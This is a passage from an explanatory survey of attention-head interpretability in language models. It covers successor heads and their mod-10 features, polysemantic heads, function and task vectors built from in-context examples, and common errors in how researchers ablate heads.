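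Circles also offer a way to understand the mod-10 features. Suppose a model represents the number $n$ partly by the pair

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

The pair $(\cos(2\pi n/10), \sin(2\pi n/10))$ has the same value for 2, 32 and 172, and adding one to $n$ rotates the point by 36 degrees. A fixed matrix can perform this rotation, so one head could increment every number with the same weights. The ten mod-10 features may then be ten points on one circle.

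Recent work on number representations fits this picture, although it isn't about successor heads. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different families of models develop equivalent wave-like representations, which are interchangeable in many of the experiments. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites findings that models encode a number by its remainders for several periods, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A head can't use a mod-10 feature to choose between 3 and 33 as the successor, because 2 and 32 share that feature, but their remainders after division by 100 would distinguish them.

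A probe can accurately read digits that the model does not turn into an answer. When Llama 3.2 1B was about to answer an addition problem, the probe in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* read the last digits of the two numbers with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Showing that a head uses the mod-10 features therefore requires changing them and observing the effect.

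### Editing a token's position

Gould and colleagues did this with vector arithmetic. If they subtract $f_5$ from the vector for "fifth" and add $f_7$, the head should respond as it does to "seventh" and favour "eighth":

$$m(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ sets the strength of the edit. This edit worked, and it was repeated for many combinations of source token and target digit. An edit counted as a success if the intended successor had the highest logit in its set. When the target digit was higher than the token's own last digit, the reported success rate was 89% for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

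Both rates appear to include cases where the two digits are equal and the edit changes nothing. Excluding those cases, the ticks in the results table give roughly 85% for numerals and 40% for months. Months also needed edits twice as strong. The features could not steer the head at all for days and letters, and the researchers found no clear relation between the features and the logits of those tokens. To the extent that L12H0 increments days and letters, it must rely on something other than these features.

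Edits towards a lower digit mostly failed, even for numerals. When the researchers edited "35" to end in 3, the head favoured a number in the forties over one in the thirties. About two-thirds of the downward edits to numbers in the twenties likewise produced a result that was ten too high.

The failures come from what Gould and colleagues call a greater-than bias. For a given input, the head tends to give higher logits to items after the successor than to items before it. If it attends to "fifth", for example, "ninth" will usually get a higher logit than "second". An edit towards a lower digit has to overcome this difference, and the mod-10 features are too weak to do so.

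The features don't explain the head's bias toward larger numbers. When the head is applied to $f_5$ alone, it raises the logits of numbers that end in 6 without favoring larger ones. It must therefore use other information about a number's size that the ten features leave out, which the researchers list as a limitation of their account. They did show that the features influence the head's output for numerals, number words and, less reliably, months.

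### L12H0 on ordinary text

All of these tests use isolated tokens. To see what L12H0 does in real sentences, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. At every position, they measured whether the head helped to predict the next token. They used mean ablation and counted only the head's direct effect on the final logits, excluding effects that pass through later layers.

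If the ablation increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the true next token, the increase was the loss that the head normally saves. The researchers then sorted these savings with four rules:

| Behaviour | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most | "14- and" continues with "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the token the head attends to most | "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT" |
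| Copying | The next token is one of the five tokens the head attends to most | An earlier word appears again |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a sequence than one of those five tokens but is not a direct successor | The head attends to "first" and the text continues with "third" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction in loss from L12H0 on ordinary text. The other three behaviours accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% matched none of the rules. Although succession accounted for less than half, its share is large for a pattern that appears only occasionally in prose, and a head with no special connection to ordered sequences would be unlikely to come near it. Some of the cases may be coincidences, since the rule for succession allows any of five tokens to supply the match.

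The share also depends on how the researchers remove the head. When they replaced its output with output recorded on a random text, succession accounted for 33%. When they let later layers respond to the change, it accounted for 27% or 30%, depending on the replacement. Succession had the largest share of the four behaviours each time. It accounted for only about 6% of the effect through later layers alone, which suggests that the head increments tokens mainly by writing directly to the final logits.

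The greater-than cases fit the bias in the head's weights, because a head that raises the logits of every later item will help when a text skips from "first" to "third" as well as when it continues with "second". The successor score could not have revealed the acronym cases, because it only covers tokens from the eight sets.

These results show that succession is often involved when L12H0 is useful, but not whether the model relies on this head whenever it has to count upwards. To test this, Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts with numbered lists from real text. Some used plain numbers, such as 6 followed by 7. Others continued "(A)" with "B", "(i)" with "ii", or a footnote marked 2 with one marked 3. In all 64, removing L12H0 lowered the logit of the correct token more than removing any other head did.

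The numbered-list test is the best evidence for the name "successor head". The previous number is often a whole line back, so the head has to find it among many other tokens as well as increment it. The researchers conclude that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists, but the test doesn't establish this. L12H0 had the largest direct effect of any head, but the model might still have continued some of the lists correctly without it. They also ran this test on only one head in one model.

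### Heads with several functions

A head that performs several distinct functions is called polysemantic, and Gould and colleagues considered L12H0 the cleanest example then known in a large language model. L12H0 may be typical in having several functions, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two things.

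They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer and used its weights to work out how much each head contributes to each feature. For each of the 144 heads, they then judged whether the ten features it contributes to most were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and the other 130 seem to have more than one function. One feature they found is a case of succession, which is active on the phrase "suspects, aged 16 to" and raises the logit of "17".

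The estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as related. Kissane and colleagues give it as "at least 90%" in their abstract, but they concede that they may have missed heads with a single function that wasn't obvious from ten features. Any such heads would lower the figure.

One head was checked without using the autoencoder. Head 2 of layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. On a test set for each task, ablating this head increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that the head has two functions, but it is little evidence about the other 129 heads.

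*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) reports much lower figures. It extends the weight test from succession to 20 relations, such as country to capital and word to first letter. The target must rank among the top ten tokens in the whole vocabulary (the top 25 for Llama 3.1, with a still larger cutoff for copying), which is stricter than the successor score, but a head needs to pass on only 15% of the pairs, which is more lenient. The paper groups the relations into four categories. Heads with relations from more than one category made up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia 6.9B and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B.

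The two sets of figures are compatible, because Elhelo and Geva could count only the functions on their list. They also put "year to following year" and "word to first letter" in the same category, so a head that did both would not count as having several functions. A head like L12H0, which handles successors and acronyms, could easily appear to have only one.

The weight test can also start from the head instead of a list. Elhelo and Geva picked out the tokens whose vectors a head's OV matrix lengthens by the largest factor. They collected the outputs the head promotes for each token and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. This gave descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One pattern maps "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". It resembles succession, but a test using the eight sets would have missed it.

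How many functions a head has depends partly on how broadly we describe them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had named after one narrow task. One of these heads computes the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also attends between the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and between the pieces of long words. The head's activations formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the researchers are fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

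Luger and colleagues reached a different view of a head named for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seemed to have the broader function of helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the text was about to mention. They lean towards calling this a single function but aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

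L12H0 raises the same difficulty. A broader function of moving forward in a sequence could cover both succession and greater-than cases, but it is harder to think of one that also covers acronyms. The name "successor head" is safest if it means only that the head favours the next item when it attends to one in an ordered sequence. This doesn't describe most of what the head does on the Pile.

### Writing a successor and attending to the right token

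The successor score ignores where a head attends, so a head could score 1.0 without incrementing anything in a real prompt. Elhelo and Geva measured how much this matters for a relation close to succession, mapping a year to the next year. They scored each head in Pythia 12B from its weights, then again from its output on prompts such as "This is a document about 1728". The two scores had a correlation of 0.90 when they forced each head to attend only to the year, and 0.78 when the heads could attend anywhere. The weights still predicted behaviour well, but these prompts make attention easy because the year is the last token, so a head only has to attend to its current position. In a numbered list, it has to attend to the previous number, which is much further back.

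The heads whose weights score highest matter for the task. When Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the top heads for this relation to zero, Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming the following year fell from 0.92 to 0. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 0.87. Removing the year heads lowered accuracy on other relations only from 0.83 to 0.79, so the damage was fairly specific. But they removed heads in groups of up to 150, so the result doesn't show that each head increments years.

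By their criteria, 22 heads in Pythia 12B and 47 in GPT-2 XL map a year to the next one, whereas L12H0 is the only successor head in Pythia-1.4B. The models, tokens and thresholds all differ, and a 15% threshold admits heads that increment only some of the years.

Weight tests also depend on the tokenizer, because the score is defined for pairs of single tokens. Elhelo and Geva dropped any relation for which a tokenizer left 30 or fewer such pairs, so they give no results for years in Llama 3.1. A model may continue such a sequence well even though the test can't be applied to it.

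Some researchers now look for successor heads by their attention patterns. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose candidates for a successor test in three models by how strongly the last item in a sequence attends to itself. A head can show this pattern without writing the next item. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how small models learn to count, uses the term "successor-like" for heads that attend from a character to the separator just before it, explicitly without assuming that these heads increment anything.

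## Finding function-vector heads by patching activations

The weight test for successor heads starts from a single input token, such as "Monday", but no single token specifies a task that a prompt demonstrates with examples. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the relation between the words in each pair defines the task of giving opposites. Todd and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose output, when copied into a different run, makes the model do the task.

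The researchers began with a simpler experiment on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without any examples. GPT-J gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The stream at that point evidently contains some information about the task, but it is the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so the researchers next looked for the heads that supply the information.

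### Scoring heads on shuffled examples

For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues built a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts. Each prompt has ten correct example pairs followed by a new input, the query, and they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They recorded what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ writes at the last token of each prompt and took the average:

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

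Because the queries differ, averaging the head's outputs should remove most of the information specific to any one query and keep what the prompts share, including the task.

They then made 25 new prompts per task by shuffling the examples' answers so that they no longer matched their inputs. A shuffled antonym prompt might pair "hot" with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The examples still show what kind of word to give, but not the rule for choosing it.

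While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, the researchers replaced one head's output at the last token with its average from the correct prompts. If $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$, the head's causal indirect effect is the gain in that probability:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

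Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt ends with "big", so the correct answer is "small". With invented probabilities, patching three heads in turn might give:

| Head patched | Probability of "small" | Causal indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | |
| A | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.03 |

Head A's average output comes almost entirely from prompts about other words, so it probably contains little information about "small". The gain more likely comes from information about the task.

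One prompt is weak evidence, so Todd and colleagues averaged over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for each task and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. The result is the average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \Big[\ \underset{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\ \Big]$$

In the same invented example, suppose patching head A on a second antonym prompt raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.13. The head's average effect on antonyms is then 0.06. If its average effect is 0.04 on a capital-city task and 0.05 on a plurals task, its average indirect effect over the three tasks is 0.05.

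That is close to the highest value in the real experiment. The best head scored about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so patching even the most influential head alone raises the correct answer's probability by only about five percentage points.

For GPT-J, the average covers 18 tasks. Each task requires an answer that is not in the prompt, and given ten examples, the model did better on each than it would have by always giving the most common answer. A head that matters for only one task could easily miss the top of the ranking. Todd and colleagues found that the leading heads were fairly consistent across tasks, although none of the 18 was a reasoning problem.

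The top ten heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token of a prompt, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but only some of them behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

### Adding the heads together

A function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs for one task. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the highest average indirect effects, the vector for task $t$ is

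$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

The same heads contribute to every function vector in a model, while their averages differ by task. To use the vector, the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, at one layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" usually adds the vector at a layer about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. It uses 10 heads in GPT-J because accuracy stopped improving much beyond that number for most tasks. In larger models it keeps the number roughly proportional to the total, with 20 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, or about 2% of the heads in each case. The cut-off is a practical choice based on how well the vector works, so the eleventh head in GPT-J may well do the same job as the tenth.

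Adding the whole sum at one layer puts some heads' outputs far from the layers that produced them. For example, one of GPT-J's ten heads is in layer 24, but its output is added at layer 9. To check whether this matters, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer. The two methods usually reached about the same peak accuracy, but on prompts without examples, adding each output at its own layer worked better for past tenses and worse for French translation.

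### How much of the task the vector restores

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on over 40 tasks in models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added the vectors to prompts with shuffled examples and to zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

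| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | Zero-shot | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot results are more impressive because the vector has to supply nearly all the information about the task. A shuffled prompt still contains the format and the kind of answer expected, and GPT-J gets 39.1% right from that alone.

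These percentages cover only queries that the model already answers correctly when given ten examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of those answers that the vector recovers, not its accuracy on all queries. When Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J zero-shot test without this filter, the results were very similar, with small drops on a few tasks.

Adding a function vector built from selected heads also worked better than adding the average residual stream. In GPT-J, adding the average stream gave 79.5% accuracy on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. The other information in the full stream seems to interfere when the prompt contains no examples.

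On 34 further tasks, average zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on four of the tasks: making the first letter lowercase, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms and judging sentiment. So the method can find heads that serve many tasks without producing a working vector for every task.

### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

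A function vector could depend on the layout of the prompts used to build it. Todd and colleagues built theirs from prompts that label each input "Q:" and each answer "A:", then tested the vectors in GPT-J on 20 other templates, such as "Input:" and "Output:" or "x:" and "f(x):". Adding the vector raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled prompts and from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts. The results varied widely between templates, with a standard deviation of about 17 points on zero-shot prompts. All 20 templates present an input followed by its answer, so they are an easier test than multiple-choice questions or another language.

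The researchers also tested the vector in ordinary sentences, which are less like the original prompts. They inserted words into unfinished sentences such as "The word 'x', means" and added the vector at the last token and at every token GPT-J then generated. They counted a success if the correct answer appeared within five tokens, or within ten for capital cities. The ranges below cover the different sentences they tried.

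| Task | GPT-J alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0–3% | 46–68% |
| English to French | 0% | 19–51% |
| Capitalization | 4–13% | 76–98% |
| Past tenses | 0–1% | 16–67% |
| Plurals | 0% | 36–83% |
| Capital cities | 4–23% | 57–72% |

GPT-J with the antonym vector wrote that "limitless" means "finite". It also completed a sentence by giving "correct" as a synonym for "erroneous", so the vector can override the task stated in the sentence. The French vector came from a one-word task, but it sometimes made the model write the rest of the sentence in French.

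Accuracy still depended on the wording. For four of the five tasks tested on the same sentences, it was lowest on "When I think of x, I usually", where many continuations would be natural. Vectors taken from prompts with demonstrations also worked poorly on a state-tracking task described in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), in which a specially adapted coding model continues traces of a changing state. The researchers therefore had to estimate the heads' outputs from the traces themselves.

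### Why the vector stops working in late layers

Function vectors work best when added to the early or middle layers. Their effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model and is close to zero in the last layers. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the drop comes after layer 48.

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation of how the vectors work, which is that the capital-city vector, for example, only raises the logits of capital cities. The residual stream carries anything added to it through to the unembedding matrix, so if that explanation were right, the vector should work about as well in the last layer as in layer 9. Since it doesn't, the layers in between must be doing something with it. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation that later parts of the model carry out.

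The antonym task supports this conclusion with a short argument. Suppose the vector $v$ worked by moving each word's embedding $w$ to that of its opposite $w'$. Opposites go both ways, so

$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero and each word would be its own antonym. Therefore, no fixed shift between word embeddings can produce antonyms, but adding one fixed function vector does.

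A fixed shift can't explain sequences that wrap around either. If it turned each day into the next, seven shifts would lead back to the starting day, so the shift would have to be zero. Yet a "next item" function vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without the vector, the model had repeated the input. The experiment doesn't show which later component finds the successor.

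Todd and colleagues also looked at which words the capital-city vector promotes when the query is "South Africa". The first token of "Pretoria" gained the most, 4.7 in log probability, followed by the beginnings of other South African place names. "London" gained only 1.3 and "Moscow" 1.1. The vector would have to contain every country's capital to supply the answer by itself, so the model must be combining the vector with the query.

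### Reading the vector as words

Multiplying a function vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words it would promote directly. The top words for GPT-J's capital-city vector are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The plural vector gives plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets", and the antonym vector gives words loosely related to reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart". The French vector gives mostly nonsense, although it works about as well as the antonym vector.

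Todd and colleagues tested whether these words account for the effect by constructing new vectors that promote the same words. One version matches the 100 most probable tokens, and another matches the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They then used both as function vectors on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J.

| Task | Original vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
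| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens mostly fails, so a readable list of words is a poor guide to what the vector does. The capital-city task is the main exception, which makes sense because it has a small set of familiar answers.

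The last column is harder to interpret. A residual-stream vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so 50,000 token probabilities should determine nearly everything about it except its length, which the rescaling before the unembedding removes. The remaining losses could come from a different length or from small errors in the match, so the top-100 results are stronger evidence that the vector contains something beyond the token probabilities it decodes to.

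Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found even less readable content. Across 12 tasks and six models, vectors that gave over 90% accuracy still decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, a vector could steer the model to the correct answer even though that answer was not among the top ten tokens decoded from the unsteered model's residual stream at any layer.

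Nadaf's vectors differ from those of Todd and colleagues because they include the contributions of every head and MLP up to that layer. Nadaf computed them by subtracting the average residual stream on zero-shot prompts from the average on prompts with examples. The study, by a single independent researcher, supports the view that a task vector can work without being readable as words, but it provides no evidence about particular heads.

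### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build a new task from the vectors of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and combined them:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

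The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and keep "capital", and the addition then supplies "last". For the list above, the composed vector should make the model answer "Paris".

The results depended heavily on the task and the model. The next table compares accuracy when a model is given ten examples, a vector extracted directly for the combined task, or the composed vector. These accuracies cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with ten examples.

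| Task on the last item | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give its capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give its capital | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Give its capital | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Translate it into French | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Translate it into French | Llama 2 13B | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| Translate it into French | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

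In GPT-J, the composed capital-city vector was nearly twice as accurate as prompting with ten examples. In Llama 2 13B, however, it was about half as accurate as the extracted vector, and the composed vector for French translation failed in all three models. The researchers suggest that composition works when one mechanism selects an item from the list and another transforms it. That fits the capital-city result in two of the models but doesn't explain why it was so different in Llama 2 13B.

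### Task vectors from the whole residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar effect at about the same time without selecting any heads. They describe in-context learning as two steps. The model first compresses the examples $S$ into a task vector $\theta(S)$ and then applies it to the query $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

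Here $T$ is the model's ordinary output for the whole prompt, and $f$ is the same model given only the query and the task vector.

Their prompts separate inputs from answers with an arrow, as in "Apple → Red". To make a vector that doesn't depend on the real query, they end the prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the whole residual-stream vector at the final arrow after a chosen layer. They then run the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replace the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one.

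Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks in seven models. The task vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of prompts with examples, while the models reached only 10% to 20% accuracy with neither the vector nor examples. In LLaMA 13B, for instance, accuracy on capital cities was 17% without examples, 84% with the task vector and 86% with examples. The vector was less reliable for naming the previous letter of the alphabet, where accuracy was 34%, compared with 50% with examples.

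They also tested task vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. Given examples of turning verbs into the past tense, a model answered correctly 96% of the time. When the researchers inserted a task vector for the "-ing" form into the same prompts, the model gave that form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted vector in 77% and 78% of cases. The model evidently relied much more on the vector than on the examples, which it could still attend to.

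Task vectors look stronger than the average residual stream that Todd and colleagues tested, which reached only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Todd and colleagues added their average to the existing stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream at that position. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer on separate test questions and used different tasks.

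The function vector is more informative than the task vector for finding particular heads. The task vector includes everything that heads and MLPs have written at the arrow up to the chosen layer, so it shows that task information is present there but not how it got there. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples in the prompt. Attention heads could form such a combination because they compute weighted sums over earlier positions, but the conjecture doesn't identify which heads do so.

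### Vectors trained directly

It is also possible to obtain a task vector without taking anything from the model's activations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, start with a vector $\theta$, add it to the residual stream on zero-shot prompts, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to query $x$. The model's own weights stay fixed.

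They tested seven tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, including capital cities, antonyms and sentiment. Adding a trained vector at the last token in layer 16 gave an average accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 37.3% for function vectors and slightly under 80% for ordinary prompts with eight examples. Todd and colleagues recommend adding function vectors a third of the way through the model. Layer 16 is deeper than that, which probably puts function vectors at a disadvantage, but trained vectors did better at every layer.

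This success shows that one vector at one position can be enough to make the later layers do a task. It also suggests that function vectors perform worse partly because of how researchers extract them, rather than because of a limit on what the later layers can do with a vector.

A trained vector's success does not show that the model forms the same vector when it reads examples, or that any head produces it. Gradient descent can arrive at any vector that yields the right answers, which may be one the model never uses by itself. A trained vector's high score therefore doesn't support the label "function-vector head". Researchers may also have chosen the right heads even if a function vector scores low.

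The "key heads" that Yang and colleagues identify read the inserted vector, whereas the heads that Todd and colleagues found produce the outputs from which the function vector is built. To find the key heads, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each head after the insertion point affects the correct answer once the vector is present, and took the top 10%. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy far more than ablating random ones. The key heads lie mostly just after the insertion layer and in the final layers.

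A trained vector can also represent something narrower than the name of its task suggests. A vector trained on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46.2% on the similar test RTE and at most 1.3% on five other tasks. SNLI and RTE share the answers "true" and "false", and 46.2% is about what guessing between two answers gives. The vector seems to have transferred the answer words rather than the ability to judge the sentences.

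Two of the findings challenge Todd and colleagues' account of late layers. Vectors trained and inserted in late layers still have some effect, so there is no depth beyond which all vectors stop working. Yang and colleagues also found that a linear map could describe most of a vector's effect on the final layer, although the layers in between contain many nonlinear steps.

The linear result comes from a sentiment task with two possible answers. In the linear approximation, the vector shifts the final residual stream by the same amount for every query. This shift can make "positive" and "negative" the two most likely outputs, and the model's existing representation of the review can then determine which one ranks higher. The same shift could not produce a different capital for each country. The triggering account therefore still seems right for the tasks Todd and colleagues based it on, but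 a vector for a classification task may do something simpler.

### Images and harder tasks

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the patching method to two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt contains four images, each with a pair of objects in the same relation, such as one above the other, followed by a new image in which the model must identify the matching object. For the uninformative prompts, they chose example pairs whose relations were all different. For each relation, they selected the ten heads with the highest effects, and again found most of them in the middle layers.

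The models were poor at the task. On synthetic images, Qwen3-VL reached 26.8% accuracy with four examples and OpenFlamingo 9.7%, so there was little ability for a vector to capture. On images of objects not used to build the vectors, the extracted vector gave Qwen3-VL 23.3% accuracy, just above the 21.3% it achieved with examples. Further training of the vector raised this to 72.2%, but as with other trained vectors, that gain is not evidence about the ten heads.

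Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for basic relations to handle relations they had not trained on, such as "above and to the left". They weighted each basic relation's vector by how well it predicted the answer in one example image. With the combined vectors, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1%, compared with 28.7% when it had four examples in the prompt.

Fixed vectors have more trouble with tasks that take several steps. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report that they can recover much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks like capitalization but fail on multi-step reasoning. Their analysis gives one possible reason. Before the output matrix, a head's result $u$ on a prompt with examples is exactly

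$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would produce if it could not attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and $b$ is what it takes from them. Examples thus add something to the head's output and also scale down the rest. A fixed vector can imitate the addition, but the scaling depends on the query being processed.

Xiong and colleagues recorded both parts and reapplied them on zero-shot prompts, which worked better overall than function vectors and three other methods across eight tasks. The layers and token positions that mattered most differed between tasks. The analysis did not rank individual heads, but these differences are a reason to be cautious about using one list of function-vector heads per model. A ranking averaged over 18 short word tasks may leave out heads that matter for a maths problem.

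## Testing a label by ablation

A head can score high enough for any of the three labels even if the model performs the task just as well without it. Researchers therefore usually ablate the top-scoring heads and check whether the model gets worse at the task. The heads that seem to matter can change depending on where in the layer researchers intervene, what they replace the head's output with, how they measure the damage and what they compare it with.

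### Removing one head and nothing else

GPT-2's code follows the textbook version of attention, with the heads' results joined end to end in one long vector. Each head has its own slice of this vector until the model multiplies the vector by the output matrix, after which every entry can contain contributions from every head.

Suppose a layer has two heads whose results are single numbers, 3 for head A and 1 for head B. The output matrix adds A + 2B to the first entry of the residual stream and 2A − B to the second.

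| Intervention | Added to first entry | Added to second entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Zero head A before the output matrix | 2 | −1 |
| Zero the first entry after the output matrix | 0 | 5 |

The intervention in the last row deletes the 2 that head B adds to the first entry and leaves the 6 that head A adds to the second, so it doesn't remove head A.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing ablation code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt gave four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads in both ways and recorded how much the log-probability of that word fell. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.057, and the two methods had no top-five heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2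 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

The error is easy to miss because the faulty code still runs and produces a ranking. To catch it, Huang's code tests that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's slice and that undoing the intervention restores the original output. Setting the head's block of the output matrix to zero, as Ma and Okazaki did with retrieval heads, also removes only that head.

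### Choosing a replacement

To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output or, in resample ablation, its output from a different prompt. Resample ablation is common, but its result depends on the prompt chosen, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged the effects over 15 other prompts.

Zero is the simplest replacement value for a head's output, but it has the weakest justification. A head outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, and this is almost never exactly zero. Performance may therefore drop because the later layers get an input unlike those they received in training, and not because the head's contribution is missing. Huang used zero ablation throughout and lists this as a limitation.

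Zero can also insert information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. They place any replacement value $v$ for a component on a scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on the original. On this scale, +1 is the original value and −1 is the other prompt's value. At 0, the component no longer indicates which statement the model is reading.

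Suppose a component has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. Then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4, so replacing the value with zero gives $\lambda = -2$. The ablation therefore inserts a signal for "false", twice as far from neutral as the one the false version produces, rather than removing the signal for "true".

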